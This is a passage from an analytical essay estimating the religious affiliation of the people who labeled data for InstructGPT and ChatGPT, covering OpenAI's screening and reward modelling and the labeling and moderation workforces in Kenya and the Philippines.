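| Brazilian, Colombian | 2 | 16% | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Zimbabwean | 1 | 10% (assumed) | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Albanian | 1 | 5% (assumed) | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| All | 18 | | 2.27 (13%) | 5.13 (28%) |

If the labelers were typical of their countries, about two of the 18 would have no religion. If they were less religious than their compatriots to the same degree as Mechanical Turk workers, about five would have none. That difference was measured only among American workers, and if it applies only to the three American labelers, the estimate is about three of the 18 (18%).

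The assumed figures make little difference, because the three Americans, the Canadian and the Uruguayan account for three-quarters of the expected unaffiliated labelers in a random draw. Doubling the percentages for all 13 others raises the two estimates to only 16% and 35%. For half of the 18 to be unaffiliated, the selection odds ratio would have to be about 21, five times as high as on Mechanical Turk. Most of the labelers who answered were therefore probably religious, at least in the sense of naming a religion.

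The estimate doesn't measure how devout the labelers were, since a Filipino labeler who never goes to Mass still counts as Catholic. All the labelers were adults, but Our World in Data's *Religious composition* (2025) explains that Pew's estimates, such as the one for Uruguay, also include children, usually on the assumption that they share their mother's religion.

Eighteen answers are also too few to describe the whole team precisely. Even if the respondents were a random sample of exactly 40 labelers, four Filipino respondents would be consistent with anywhere from 4 to 16 Filipinos on the team. The respondents volunteered, so they may not have been a random sample. We don't know whether the labelers who didn't answer came from the same countries, or whether the respondents did more or less of the ranking than the others.

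Nationality is also a poor guide to where someone lives or grew up. A Bangladeshi citizen on Upwork might have lived in Toronto since childhood. The expected number of unaffiliated labelers is five, but the actual number could easily be anywhere from two to eight by chance, even if every figure in the table is right.

### How screening can hide a labeler's beliefs

A mostly religious team can still produce secular labels if OpenAI selects people for their agreement with its researchers. Candidates for the InstructGPT team took a screening test with four parts:

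1. They flagged sensitive prompts and replies, and the researchers compared their flags with their own. "Sensitive" meant anything that could cause strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political text.
2. They ranked several replies to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured how often they agreed.
3. They wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded on a scale from one to seven.
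4. They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to look for a team that could cover many groups between them.

The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flags and rankings and a grade of six out of seven for the written answers. The researchers made the final choice subjectively.

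Suppose the flagging part had 100 items, ten of them about religion, and a devout candidate agreed with the researchers on 72 of the other 90. If her convictions led her to disagree on all ten religious items, she would score 72% and might not get the job. If she instead guessed the researchers' answers to those ten and got eight right, she would score 80% and pass. OpenAI would then have a devout labeler who had shown she could judge religious material as its researchers did.

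But the test would hardly filter out religious views if few items concerned religion. With only two religious items and the same 80% agreement on the rest, the candidate could follow her convictions and still score about 78%. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many items concerned religion, so we don't know whether the screening filtered out religious judgments.

OpenAI's other results are little evidence that the screening made labelers think alike. OpenAI hired a second group through the same vendors without giving them the test, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened labelers. Both groups also preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of the older GPT-3 at about the same rate.

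The labelers' individual tastes seem to have mattered only slightly on the average prompt. Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of labelers in the group left out. But few of the prompts raised moral questions, so a disagreement confined to religion would barely affect these percentages.

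### What the labelers were told to prefer

Once hired, the labelers received detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. All 19 survey respondents agreed that the instructions made it clear what they were supposed to do. OpenAI says the model reflects its researchers' preferences as well as the labelers', because the researchers gave the labelers instructions, direct feedback and informal advice.

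In the final evaluations, labelers were instructed to favor replies that were helpful, truthful and harmless. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant" trying to help with the task. A Catholic labeler might want to hear about prayer from a friend but find it out of place from customer service. When labeling training data, the labelers put helpfulness first, but they also marked replies as inappropriate for a customer assistant where this applied.

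The researchers also told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", and they suspect this is one reason InstructGPT hedged so much, even on simple questions. Labelers following that rule would probably rate a reply that set out several views on whether God exists higher than one that simply said yes or no, so the rule favors neutrality rather than atheism. A religious user may still see a chatbot that never takes a position on God as secular.

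Few of the training prompts asked for a moral judgment. Among the prompts whose answers labelers ranked, they marked about 1.1% as requests of this kind. The researchers changed the marking system during the project, so not every prompt was checked. If the share holds for all 33,207 prompts, there were about 365 such requests. Among the prompts for which labelers wrote example answers, the share was 0.3%, or about 40 prompts. Religion could also come up in a story or a letter of condolence, so these numbers don't include every prompt where a labeler's beliefs could matter.

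A small amount of data can still affect a model's behavior. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in French, for example, although more than 96% of the data was in English. A few hundred rankings on moral questions might therefore have influenced its answers to many others.

For most comparisons, OpenAI paid only one labeler, to save money, so there was no majority vote to overrule an unusual opinion. The reward model combined the opinions instead. Suppose that 72% of labelers, as in the estimate with strong selection, preferred a reply that mentioned prayer, and the other 28% preferred one that didn't. In a reward model that fitted their choices perfectly, the difference between the two replies' scores would be the logarithm of the odds:

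$$s_{\text{prayer}}-s_{\text{no prayer}}=\ln\frac{0.72}{0.28}\approx 0.94$$

The final stage of training would then push the language model toward the majority's choice, though a penalty would limit how far it moved from its starting point. If religion had decided the rankings in a team like this one, InstructGPT should have become more religious.

### Whether the models' opinions match the labelers

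The best-known evidence that OpenAI's models took on their labelers' opinions comes from Santurkar and colleagues, who compared the models' answers with Pew polls. Their scores by religion support the claim that the labelers were secular less strongly than the summary of the findings does. In the table, a score of 1 would mean a perfect match with a given group of Americans.

| Americans' religion | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-003 |
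|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant | 0.787 | 0.712 | 0.694 |
| Roman Catholic | 0.792 | 0.714 | 0.701 |
| Jewish | 0.772 | 0.707 | 0.706 |
| Muslim | 0.774 | 0.704 | 0.696 |
| Hindu | 0.775 | 0.702 | 0.706 |
| Buddhist | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.709 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.789 | 0.714 | 0.699 |
| Agnostic | 0.767 | 0.714 | 0.716 |
| Atheist | 0.759 | 0.706 | 0.713 |

Davinci is a base model, and the other two were also trained on human feedback. Davinci was closer to Protestants than to atheists by 0.028, while text-davinci-003 was closer to atheists than to Protestants by 0.019. The order did reverse, but text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from every group. It was 0.093 further from Protestants and 0.046 further from atheists.

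Much of the general drop probably comes from how the models spread probability across the answer options. Text-davinci-003 usually gave more than 99% to a single option, while people in any large group disagree. If 60% of a group answers yes to a yes-or-no question, a model that splits its answers evenly scores 0.9. A model that always answers yes scores only 0.6, even though that is the majority's answer. Davinci's higher scores therefore don't necessarily mean that its answers reflected anyone's opinions.

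"Not religious" also only loosely describes the people text-davinci-003 resembled. The model was close to atheists and agnostics, but it matched Americans who describe their religion as "nothing in particular" slightly less closely than it matched Catholics. By attendance at services, it best matched people who go a few times a year (0.705, compared with 0.700 for those who never go).

Among the larger models, text-davinci-001 best matches the process Ouyang and colleagues describe. OpenAI trained it on answers written by people, and it was slightly closer to Protestants than to atheists. If the labelers' answers had carried a strong secular slant, it should have appeared here, though this model isn't evidence about the effect of rankings. The models closer to atheists than to Protestants are text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a different base model, code-davinci-002,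 and then improved it to make text-davinci-003. Comparing davinci with text-davinci-003 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

Santurkar and colleagues wrote that the groups these models resembled "line up with" the InstructGPT labelers. Even if the same people labeled data for OpenAI's commercial models, they match those groups much better on some traits than on others.

It fits education best. Text-davinci-003 was closer to Americans with a postgraduate degree (0.716) than to those who hadn't finished high school (0.684), while davinci showed the opposite pattern. Nearly all the labelers in the survey had degrees. Age also fits, but only weakly. Text-davinci-003 was closest to Americans aged 30 to 49, but the scores of all four age groups were within 0.006 of each other.

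The model's opinions probably don't match the labelers' religions. Most people on a team with this many Filipinos and Bangladeshis were likely Catholics, other Christians or Muslims. If their religion had shaped the model's opinions, we might expect the model to resemble American Catholics and Muslims more than atheists, but it resembled atheists more. This is a weak test, because Muslims in Bangladesh and the United States may disagree about most of the subjects in a Pew poll.

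The labelers' education could explain a shift toward the views of American atheists and agnostics, even if none of the labelers were atheists. Santurkar and colleagues scored each trait separately, so if secular Americans are more likely to be graduates, a model that answers like a graduate will also look more secular. Religious graduates in Manila and Dhaka might have produced such a model by preferring careful, well-informed replies. To test this, researchers would need to compare the model's answers with those of religious and secular Americans who have the same level of education.

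Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 lean conservative on questions about religion, which is also weak evidence against a simple secular slant. It is weak because only 12 of the 1,498 questions are about religion, including one on whether it is good or bad for society that fewer Americans belong to an organized religion. The scores by religion therefore depend almost entirely on other subjects, such as guns, privacy and driverless cars.

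## Kenya's labeling companies and their workers

None of the 18 InstructGPT labelers who gave a nationality was Kenyan. Kenyans helped build ChatGPT in a separate job, labeling violent, hateful and sexual text so that OpenAI could train a filter. They did not rank the chatbot's answers, so however devout they were, their religion had little opportunity to affect what ChatGPT says about God or grief.

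### Sama's contracts with OpenAI

The workers were employees of Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. OpenAI began sending text to Kenya in November 2021, under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. Sama divided around three dozen workers into teams to label sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

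The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150–250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. That leaves between two and eight minutes per passage.

OpenAI used the labeled passages to train a detector for toxic text. The detector went into ChatGPT, where it could block toxic replies before users saw them. OpenAI also used the labeling work to help remove toxic text from its models' training data.

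In February 2022, Sama started a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, some of them illegal in the United States. Within weeks, Sama ended all its work for OpenAI, eight months earlier than planned. The best-documented Kenyan labeling job for a chatbot involved a few dozen people for a few months.

The labelers' beliefs could have affected some of the labels, most likely on the hate-speech team, because one reader may see a sermon against homosexuality as hateful and another may see it as ordinary teaching. If devout labelers had let such sermons pass, the filter would have blocked less religious text. If they had been quick to flag insults to Christianity or Islam, it would have blocked more of those insults. Neither tendency would make a chatbot more secular. A filter also only blocks text, so it can't add a mention of prayer to a reply.

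On the other two teams, the categories gave labelers' religious beliefs less chance to affect the labels. One labeler read an explicit story that begins with a rape, but in which the victim later starts to take part. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence, and the documents Perrigo saw contain no answer. Her question was about consent, and a labeler who thought the whole story sinful would still have had to decide whether it was violent.

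Workers also had a financial reason to keep their own views out of the labels. Sama paid junior labelers a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of around $70 for the explicit material and a commission for accuracy and speed. More senior labelers checked their work, so a labeler whose convictions led her to disagree with them could lose part of her pay.

Okolo and Tano (2024) argue in *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market* that labelers generally have to fit their work into strict categories that reflect Western views. They cite American racial categories, which make little sense in many of the countries where labelers live. They don't discuss religious categories, but labelers would face the same constraint if a client's definition of hate speech differed from their own.

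### Other vendors, and the position in 2026

Sama's work for Meta was much larger than its work for OpenAI. Until 2023 it included moderating content on Facebook, a job that then moved to another company, Majorel. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, argue that moderators' decisions end up in AI models because companies train language models on social media posts. A deleted post may never reach the training data, so moderation could influence a model. But the influence would be indirect and very hard to trace to a moderator's religion.

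Sama later labeled data for Meta's smart glasses. HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) describes recordings of bank cards, pornography and people in bathrooms that labelers in Nairobi reportedly had to view. Kenya's data protection authority confirmed in March 2026 that it was investigating. This work may have offended many religious workers, but describing what a video shows gives a labeler little chance to express a moral view.

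Meta then ended the contract. In April 2026 Sama gave notice to 1,108 workers in Nairobi, most of whom had worked on that contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026). Sama said at the time that it would continue to label data and evaluate models. By November it was closing down and selling its assets. It blamed lawsuits in a letter to creditors seen by Perrigo (*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026).

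Remotasks, Scale AI's platform for freelancers, had already ended much of its business in Kenya. Labelers say it cut off their access in March 2024 without paying them what it owed. Rojas reports in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* that the company said it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but that it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed tasks.

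Much less is publicly known about CloudFactory, another vendor with Kenyan workers. Seven of the 68 people who named an employer in a questionnaire by Pidoux and colleagues had worked there, compared with 48 at Sama and 14 at Majorel. Only two CloudFactory workers reported their pay, which was below $250 a month. The answers don't show which developers CloudFactory supplied or whether its workers ever ranked a chatbot's replies.

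Labeling in Kenya extended beyond these companies. When a reporter for 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* visited Nairobi in 2026, nearly everyone he spoke to had worked as a labeler or moderator or knew someone who had, and his driver also labeled data.

No one has a reliable count of these workers. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1.9 million Kenyans do digital work, but that includes far more than labeling. Pidoux and colleagues collected staff figures from company websites, including 82,000 employees for Majorel Kenya and more than three million for Africashore, another outsourcing company. Neither is believable as a count of local labelers.

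### What surveys show about the workers

The survey by Wilson and colleagues is the most useful one for finding people who work on chatbots. In December 2025, a local workers' collective sent their online form to data workers who had joined its channel on a messaging app. The form took about five minutes, and 134 people in Kenya completed it without pay. Of these, 87 were aged 20–30 and 45 were aged 30–40. There were 77 men and 57 women, and the most common monthly salary was $200–300.

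Respondents could choose several kinds of work:

| Work | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling data | 120 | 90% |
| Content moderation | 67 | 50% |
| Cleaning data | 52 | 39% |
| Verifying user preferences, for example in chatbots | 33 | 25% |

The last group matters most for the secular-labeler claim because its work is closest to preference ranking. Some Kenyans, then, do more than draw boxes and flag abuse. But "verifying user preferences" is vague. Some of the 33 may have chosen the better of two replies, while others may have checked other people's rankings.

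The survey is also weak evidence about whose models Kenyans train. It asked which big technology companies people had worked for directly, without an outsourcing company or platform in between, and 51 chose OpenAI, more than Sama had on its OpenAI teams. OpenAI may have had other Kenyan labelers, but some respondents probably counted work they got through a vendor.

Wilson and colleagues asked workers ten questions, none of them about religion. Nine covered tasks, graphic material, employers, experience, hours, pay, gender, age and country, and the last invited comments. They also did not ask about education, which makes it harder to compare these workers with other Kenyans.

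Pidoux and colleagues worked with the African Content Moderators Union, whose members helped write the questionnaire and sent it to people they knew. The survey received 81 responses. Of the 66 people who gave a location, 62 were in Kenya. Nearly all were content moderators, and only 21 had labeled data, including three who had done nothing else. The questionnaire covered employment history, contracts and problems at work, so the survey has no figure for religion.

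Of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work, 52 feared reprisals for speaking up and 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements, which helps explain why so little is known about these workers. Forty reported unclear expectations. A worker with unclear instructions has to rely more on her own judgment, so her beliefs may influence her work more than a strict set of categories would suggest. But most of these people were moderators, and their instructions may have differed from those for ranking replies.

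Both surveys reached people through organizations that campaign for better conditions. Their members may be angrier about the work than other labelers, or more willing to take risks. It is unclear whether they are also more or less religious, so adding a question about religion to these surveys would not have been enough to show how religious labelers are in general.

### How religious the workers are likely to be

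Nobody appears to have measured the religion of Kenyan labelers, so an estimate has to start with national figures. In Kenya's 2019 census, about 85% of people were Christian, 11% were Muslim and 1.6% had no religion. Kenya's Muslims live mainly on the coast and in the northeast, so most workers in a Nairobi labeling office are probably Christian.

Labelers are younger than the average adult and many live in Nairobi, and either fact could make them less religious than the census figure implies. But the census totals limit how many young people or Nairobi residents could have had no religion. About 756,000 people in Kenya had no religion, and 13.8 million were aged 18–34. Even if all 756,000 had been in that age group, only 5.5% of it would have been unaffiliated. If they had all lived in Nairobi, a city of 4.4 million, 17% of its residents would have been unaffiliated.

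These are extreme cases, because some unaffiliated Kenyans are certainly children, older people or residents of other counties. The table also includes a case in which labeling attracts unaffiliated people as strongly as Mechanical Turk did in the United States, where the selection odds ratio was 4.2.

| Assumption about unaffiliated Kenyans | Unaffiliated in the group | Unaffiliated labelers if the ratio is 4.2 |
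|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly across the population | 1.6% | 6% |
| All aged 18–34 | 5.5% | 20% |
| All living in Nairobi | 17% | 47% |

Most labelers would have a religion even in the last row. For half of them to have none, the ratio applied to the national figure would have to be above 60, about 15 times the ratio on Mechanical Turk. The first row implies that, of the 33 people in Wilson and colleagues' survey who verified user preferences, about two would be unaffiliated with strong selection and probably one or none without it.

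The census may miss some unbelievers because one member of a household usually answers for everyone. A father may describe his son as a Christian, for example, without knowing that the son has stopped believing. But the undercount would have to be very large for most Kenyan labelers to be unaffiliated.

These figures cover only affiliation, but a 2018 Pew comparison gives some evidence about religiosity. In most of the sub-Saharan African countries it covered, adults under 40 were about as likely as older adults to call religion very important in their lives. It was much more common in Europe and the Americas for young adults to be less religious than their elders. So it would be a mistake to assume that Kenya's labelers are secular just because they are young.

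The effect of education on labelers' religiosity is harder to judge. Rojas reports the sociologist Antonio Casilli's finding that labelers in many countries earn little for their level of education, and all five union members who worked with Pidoux and colleagues have degrees. In the United States, well-educated online workers are less religious than the public. But churches founded many of Kenya's schools and still sponsor them, so Kenyans with more schooling may also have had more years of prayers and religious lessons. Without a survey that breaks down Kenyan labelers' religiosity by education, there is no good way to estimate the effect.

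The way Sama hired is another reason to doubt that the American ratio applies. Sama practised "impact sourcing", which means giving digital work to people from poor communities. BigDATAwire cites a 2018 BBC estimate that about 75% of Sama's Kenyan workers lived in Kibera, a large slum in Nairobi. People hired this way had little in common with Americans who found surveys on Mechanical Turk in their spare time. The estimate is second-hand and predates the OpenAI contracts by three years, but recruiting in a poor neighborhood is unlikely to have produced a mostly atheist workforce.

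Nearly everyone on Sama's OpenAI teams probably had a religion. Among three dozen workers, we would expect fewer than one with no religion based on the census figure, or about two if we apply the American ratio.

### What workers have said about belief

Kenyan labelers who have talked publicly about their work have mainly discussed pay and health. Perrigo interviewed four Sama employees, who all said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of bestiality committed in front of a child, and called the work "torture". An atheist could have given the same testimony, though a religious person might add that such material was sinful.

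The Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi labor group with about 800 members when Rojas wrote about it in 2025, has campaigned on similar grounds. It proposed a code of conduct for the large platforms covering employment contracts, fair pay, freedom to organize, breaks and psychological support. Its vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, described spending whole days outlining the wounds of dead people in photographs and said nobody offered mental health care.

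Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, told 404 Media that he had annotated pornography for eight hours a day. He then did a second job pretending to be an AI companion in sexual chats with lonely people. He switched between male and female personas, which an algorithm assigned to suit the customer. The work left him with insomnia and post-traumatic stress, and it damaged his marriage.

Asia described the harm as a loss of feeling and intimacy with his wife. That doesn't tell us what he believes or establish a religious conflict, though many churches condemn both pornography and sex outside marriage. His account shows that a worker can spend months producing text he would never choose to write. If a devout labeler can play a sexual persona because the job requires it, she can also rate a secular answer higher when the guidelines call for it.

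## Filipino labelers and content moderators

Kenyan labelers have said little in public about their faith. Filipino workers have said more, but nearly all who discussed it were content moderators. Filipinos who label data for AI models have mostly talked about pay.

### What Filipino labelers do

Former employees of Scale AI's platform Remotasks estimated in 2023 that at least 10,000 Filipinos worked on it (Tan and Cabato, *Behind the AI boom, the armies of overseas workers in ‘digital sweatshops’*, The Washington Post, 2023). Informal government estimates put the number of Filipinos doing online "crowdwork" of all kinds at more than two million.

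Tan and Cabato describe three kinds of task. Workers distinguished pedestrians from palm trees in videos for self-driving cars, labeled pictures so that image generators could depict politicians and celebrities, and edited text so that language models such as ChatGPT would not produce gibberish. Only the text editing clearly involved language, and fixing gibberish may require grammar more than moral judgment. Scale AI has worked for OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, according to Columbia Journalism Review, but that doesn't show how many of the 10,000 workers ever worked on a chatbot's answers.

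Labeling road images is the best-documented task. Liljas's *How AI development fostered a digital ‘sweatshop’* describes a 26-year-old called Delmar, who works in a windowless room in Cagayan de Oro, a city in northern Mindanao, placing colored lines on photographs of roads. Purple marks the left edge and orange the first lane. A set of 179 images takes him about an hour and earns him around 50 US cents. He has no idea why anyone would pay for this work, and his religion has no bearing on where the lines should go.

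Appen, another vendor, has an office in Imus, a city in Cavite province near Manila. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates working conditions, estimated that about 1,400 data workers worked there in September 2024. Some tagged photos of bags, shoes and posters, while others moderated explicit material. Fairwork received 129 valid survey responses and interviewed 14 workers. Its findings cover pay, workload, contracts and management, but not religion. Appen may not record its workers' religion either. Its privacy notice gives gender, racial origin and disability, but not religion, as examples of the data it collects for equal-opportunity monitoring.

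Other Filipinos find labeling work on Upwork, where OpenAI hired some of the InstructGPT labelers. In early 2023, the news site Context spoke to John Anthony Abayari, a 25-year-old in Bulacan province, north of Manila, who labeled video for about 40,000 pesos (roughly $720) a month. He said competition for such jobs was intense. Four of the InstructGPT labelers who gave a nationality were Filipino, so some Filipinos have ranked model answers, but the workers reporters have described in detail mostly labeled images and video.

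Little is known about the situation in 2026. Fairwork settled Appen's score in October 2025, and no newer count of Remotasks workers in the Philippines seems to be public. Even a platform's own records could be wrong about where its workers are. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a seller with a Kenyan phone number who offered accounts on Outlier, another Scale AI platform, that were supposedly based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. An estimate of religiosity based on account locations would probably be too low if Kenyans were using American accounts, but about right if they were using Filipino ones.

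### Church, region and age

In the 2020 census, 78.8% of Filipinos were Roman Catholic and 6.4% were Muslim. Most of the others belonged to smaller Christian churches, such as Iglesia ni Cristo (2.6%), which was founded in the Philippines. Fewer than one person in a thousand had no religion.

A Filipino labeler's region is a better predictor of which religion she has than of whether she has one. Most Filipino Muslims live in the Bangsamoro, an autonomous region in the south where about nine in ten people are Muslim. Imus and Bulacan are heavily Catholic. Cagayan de Oro is mostly Christian too, but it is much closer to the Muslim areas, so Remotasks workers in northern Mindanao probably include more Muslims than Appen's staff in Imus.

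This census, like Kenya's, probably misses some unbelievers, so the table also includes results for national nonreligious shares of 1%, as in the InstructGPT estimate, and 5%. For each share, it shows how many labelers would have no religion if they were typical Filipinos, and how many if the selection odds ratio were 4.2, as on Mechanical Turk.

| Filipinos with no religion | Appen in Imus (1,400), typical | Appen, ratio 4.2 | Remotasks (10,000), typical | Remotasks, ratio 4.2 |
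|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 6 | 10 | 42 |
| 1% | 14 | 57 | 100 | 407 |
| 5% | 70 | 253 | 500 | 1,810 |

In the last row, more than four in five labelers would have a religion even if the census had missed at least 98% of the country's unaffiliated people and selection were as strong as on an American website.

These workers' religiosity is much less certain. Social Weather Stations, a Philippine polling organization, found that the share of Catholics attending church weekly fell from 64% in 1991 to 37% in 2013. In an office in Imus, nearly everyone might name a religion even if most of them skip Mass on a given Sunday.

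It is also unclear how devout the young graduates are. Moritz Riesewieck, a German director who filmed moderators in Manila, said in No Film School's *The Cleaners* (2018) that most younger Filipinos are "still really strong believers" and that they post Bible verses every day. That is a visitor's impression, and people who post verses are easier to notice than people who don't. Catholic orders run many of the country's universities, so a degree doesn't imply a secular education. But graduates of these universities may have stopped practicing, and national figures can't show how often that happens among labelers.

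### What moderators said about faith

Most of the evidence on faith comes from *The Cleaners*, a 2018 documentary that Riesewieck made with Hans Block about moderators working for social media companies through vendors in Manila. One of them is a devout Catholic who sees her job as a fight against sin. She compares herself to Rodrigo Duterte, then the country's president, because she thinks both are trying to keep people safe. According to No Film School, she deleted a painting of a naked Donald Trump and a photograph of a refugee child who had drowned in the Mediterranean.

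Block told the same outlet that for most of the moderators the work was "like a religious mission". Rappler reports that the directors talked to 15–20 moderators, so "most" could mean about ten people. They were also willing to risk breaking a confidentiality agreement, and Block said many urgently wanted the world to know what they did. Moderators who were proud of the job were probably more likely to come forward than those bored by it.

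Faith plays a different part in the South China Morning Post's *In the Philippines, content moderators at YouTube, Facebook and Twitter*, which carries Washington Post interviews with 14 current and former moderators in Manila. A year after leaving the job, one of them, Lester, was still haunted by the images he remembered. Every week he went to a chapel in a shopping mall, where he and a church brother asked God to "white out" the images. The article does not report that his faith had guided his decisions. Several others described a moral mission, though not necessarily a religious one, calling themselves silent heroes who protected Americans from the ills of their own society.

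Two later studies asked Filipino moderators how they cope. *Rated SPG* (Nangan, Antaran and colleagues, 2024), an undergraduate thesis, interviewed five people who moderated TikTok videos and sorted their answers under support from the employer, support from colleagues, self-care and money. In *Sa Likod ng Screen* (Santos, Villegas and colleagues, 2026), ten moderators in Cebu City mentioned friends at work, wellness programs, humor, leisure and keeping work out of their private lives.

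Neither list has a heading for faith. The lists cover only 15 people, and the researchers may have counted some people's prayer as self-care. But if most moderators understood their work as a religious mission, two sets of Filipino researchers would probably have included that in their main findings. Faith clearly matters to some moderators, but the directors may be overstating when they say "most" see their work this way.

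### How vendors chose the moderators

The directors suggest that vendors wanted workers with particular beliefs. Riesewieck said in Maier's interview *Viele motivieren sich mit ihrer Religion* ("Many motivate themselves with their religion", 2017) that the vendors advertised the country's conversion to Christianity under colonial rule as proof that "the people share our values". He also said in Fortmann's *In the Philippines Content Moderators Cleanse the Sins of the Digital World* that moderators were chosen by "mindset and personality".

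The sales pitch was aimed at American clients, though, and neither interview describes vendors asking applicants about religion. Riesewieck also told Fortmann that vendors advertised the jobs as work for "data analysts", and that recruits found out what they would be doing once training began. If so, those recruits can't have applied because they wanted to cleanse the internet.

They seem to have taken the job for economic reasons. Sarah Roberts, an information scholar at UCLA, interviewed moderators in Quezon City, next to Manila, for her book *Behind the Screen*. Jacobin's review of the book, *The Internet's Invisible Cleanup Crew* (2019), says that Filipinos took moderation work when they couldn't get more competitive call-center jobs. The South China Morning Post article says that many expected it to be easier than customer service, and that the relatively good pay attracted recent graduates.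 According to *Meet the people who scar themselves to clean up our social media*, Roberts pointed the film's directors to Manila and was their academic adviser, so her research isn't wholly independent of the film. But an economic motive fits both accounts. Block told Fortmann that many workers needed a story of sacrifice to endure the job, which would make faith more a response to the work than a reason for taking it.

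Appen now assesses moderators' mental health before hiring them and gives them a sample project of 20 tasks, according to Fairwork. These steps are meant to show whether a person can bear the material, and they don't obviously favor religious or nonreligious applicants.

### American rules and Filipino consciences

Moderators' faith can affect their decisions only where the client's rules leave room for judgment. *Better in Moderation*, a law journal article (Abuel, 2024), says that moderators rely on "a strict guide" to decide what to do, and *Understanding the Mental Well-Being of Filipino Content Moderators*, a thesis from Cavite (Andres, Item and colleagues, 2025), describes the work as strict adherence to platform policies. But Abuel also says that moderators decide by their own interpretation of those policies, so their beliefs could still influence some decisions.

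Riesewieck told Maier that Filipinos are extremely strict believers who obey authority and suspect sex and rebellion of being the devil's tools, and that this naturally affects their moderation. His description is sweeping, and the claim about obedience weakens his conclusion, because a worker who obeys authority should be more likely to follow the client's guide, even where she dislikes it.

Critics disagreed about how much the moderators' personal beliefs affect their decisions in the film. PARIS LA's *The Cleaners* says that ideas such as "sin" and "evil" influence how the moderators interpret the guidelines. The Los Angeles Times review *Chilling documentary ‘The Cleaners’ explores the costs of a corporately sanitized Internet* (2018) calls the biases in what stays online "sometimes personal, usually corporate".

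The devout moderator's two deletions don't show whether faith influenced the decisions. An atheist applying a ban on nudity would also have removed the painting of Trump, and a rule about pictures of dead children could account for the other deletion. Better evidence would come from content that the rules allow but a devout moderator might want to remove, such as jokes about the Pope. If devout moderators deleted more of those jokes than their less religious colleagues did, belief would be the likely reason. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

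Haste is another explanation for odd deletions. Riesewieck told Maier that moderators often lack a picture's context and delete too much when in doubt. He gave the example of the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, which moderators took for child pornography. A secular moderator could have misread the picture in the same way.

Sources disagree about how much time moderators have for each post. No Film School reports 25,000 posts a day, or 1.2 to 1.4 seconds each over a shift of eight to ten hours. Riesewieck estimated three to five seconds in the interview with Maier. The moderators in the South China Morning Post article made several hundred decisions a day, in shifts of up to nine hours. Making 500 decisions in a nine-hour shift would leave about a minute for each. A moderator who has a minute can look up the rule, but in one second she can only react,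 and her upbringing may well affect the reaction.

Moderators have said very little about enforcing rules they thought wrong. The 14 in Manila complained about poor psychological support, enforced silence, the difficulty of opting out and daily accuracy targets. The article gives no example of a rule that went against someone's faith. The nearest case is at Appen, which lets moderators blur explicit images. Its managers told Fairwork that if the blur prevents a correct decision, workers "have no choice but to unblur the image". A Catholic who thought it sinful to look at pornography would then have to look at it. She could ask for a transfer, but many workers felt they had little real choice about assignments.

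### Why ranking answers is different

Even a moderator whose faith did affect what she deleted might rank chatbot answers much as an unbeliever would. Moderators can remove material that their religion may plainly condemn, whereas people who rank answers usually compare two acceptable replies. For example, a widow might ask how to get through the first month alone, and one reply might suggest a support group while the other suggests calling a friend every evening. A belief in sin gives a labeler no reason to prefer either reply.

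The religious motive may not apply to data labelers either. The idea of sacrifice that Block described depends on watching hours of beheadings and child abuse. A labeler who compares recipes or cover letters endures nothing comparable, so she has less reason to think of her shift as a service to God.

Some people both moderate content and label data. Abuel notes that moderators may also label data to train AI systems, and Appen's office in Imus handles both kinds of work. But a moderator who switched from judging posts to judging model answers would get new instructions, and freelancers in particular have reason to follow them. Remotasks reserves the right to withhold pay for work it considers inaccurate. Of the 36 current and former freelancers whom Tan and Cabato interviewed, 34 had had payments delayed, reduced or canceled, sometimes without explanation. A devout labeler who wasn't sure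 whether the client wanted prayer in an answer would risk her pay by favoring an answer that included it.

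## India's labeling centres and the religions of the people they hire

Hindus make up about 80% of India's population, about the same share as Catholics in the Philippines. But Indian vendors have opened offices in a Muslim neighborhood of Kolkata, near tribal villages in Jharkhand, and in a part of Kerala where a third of the people are not Hindu. Nearly all their workers probably have a religion, and which one depends heavily on where the office is.

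### How many people label data in India

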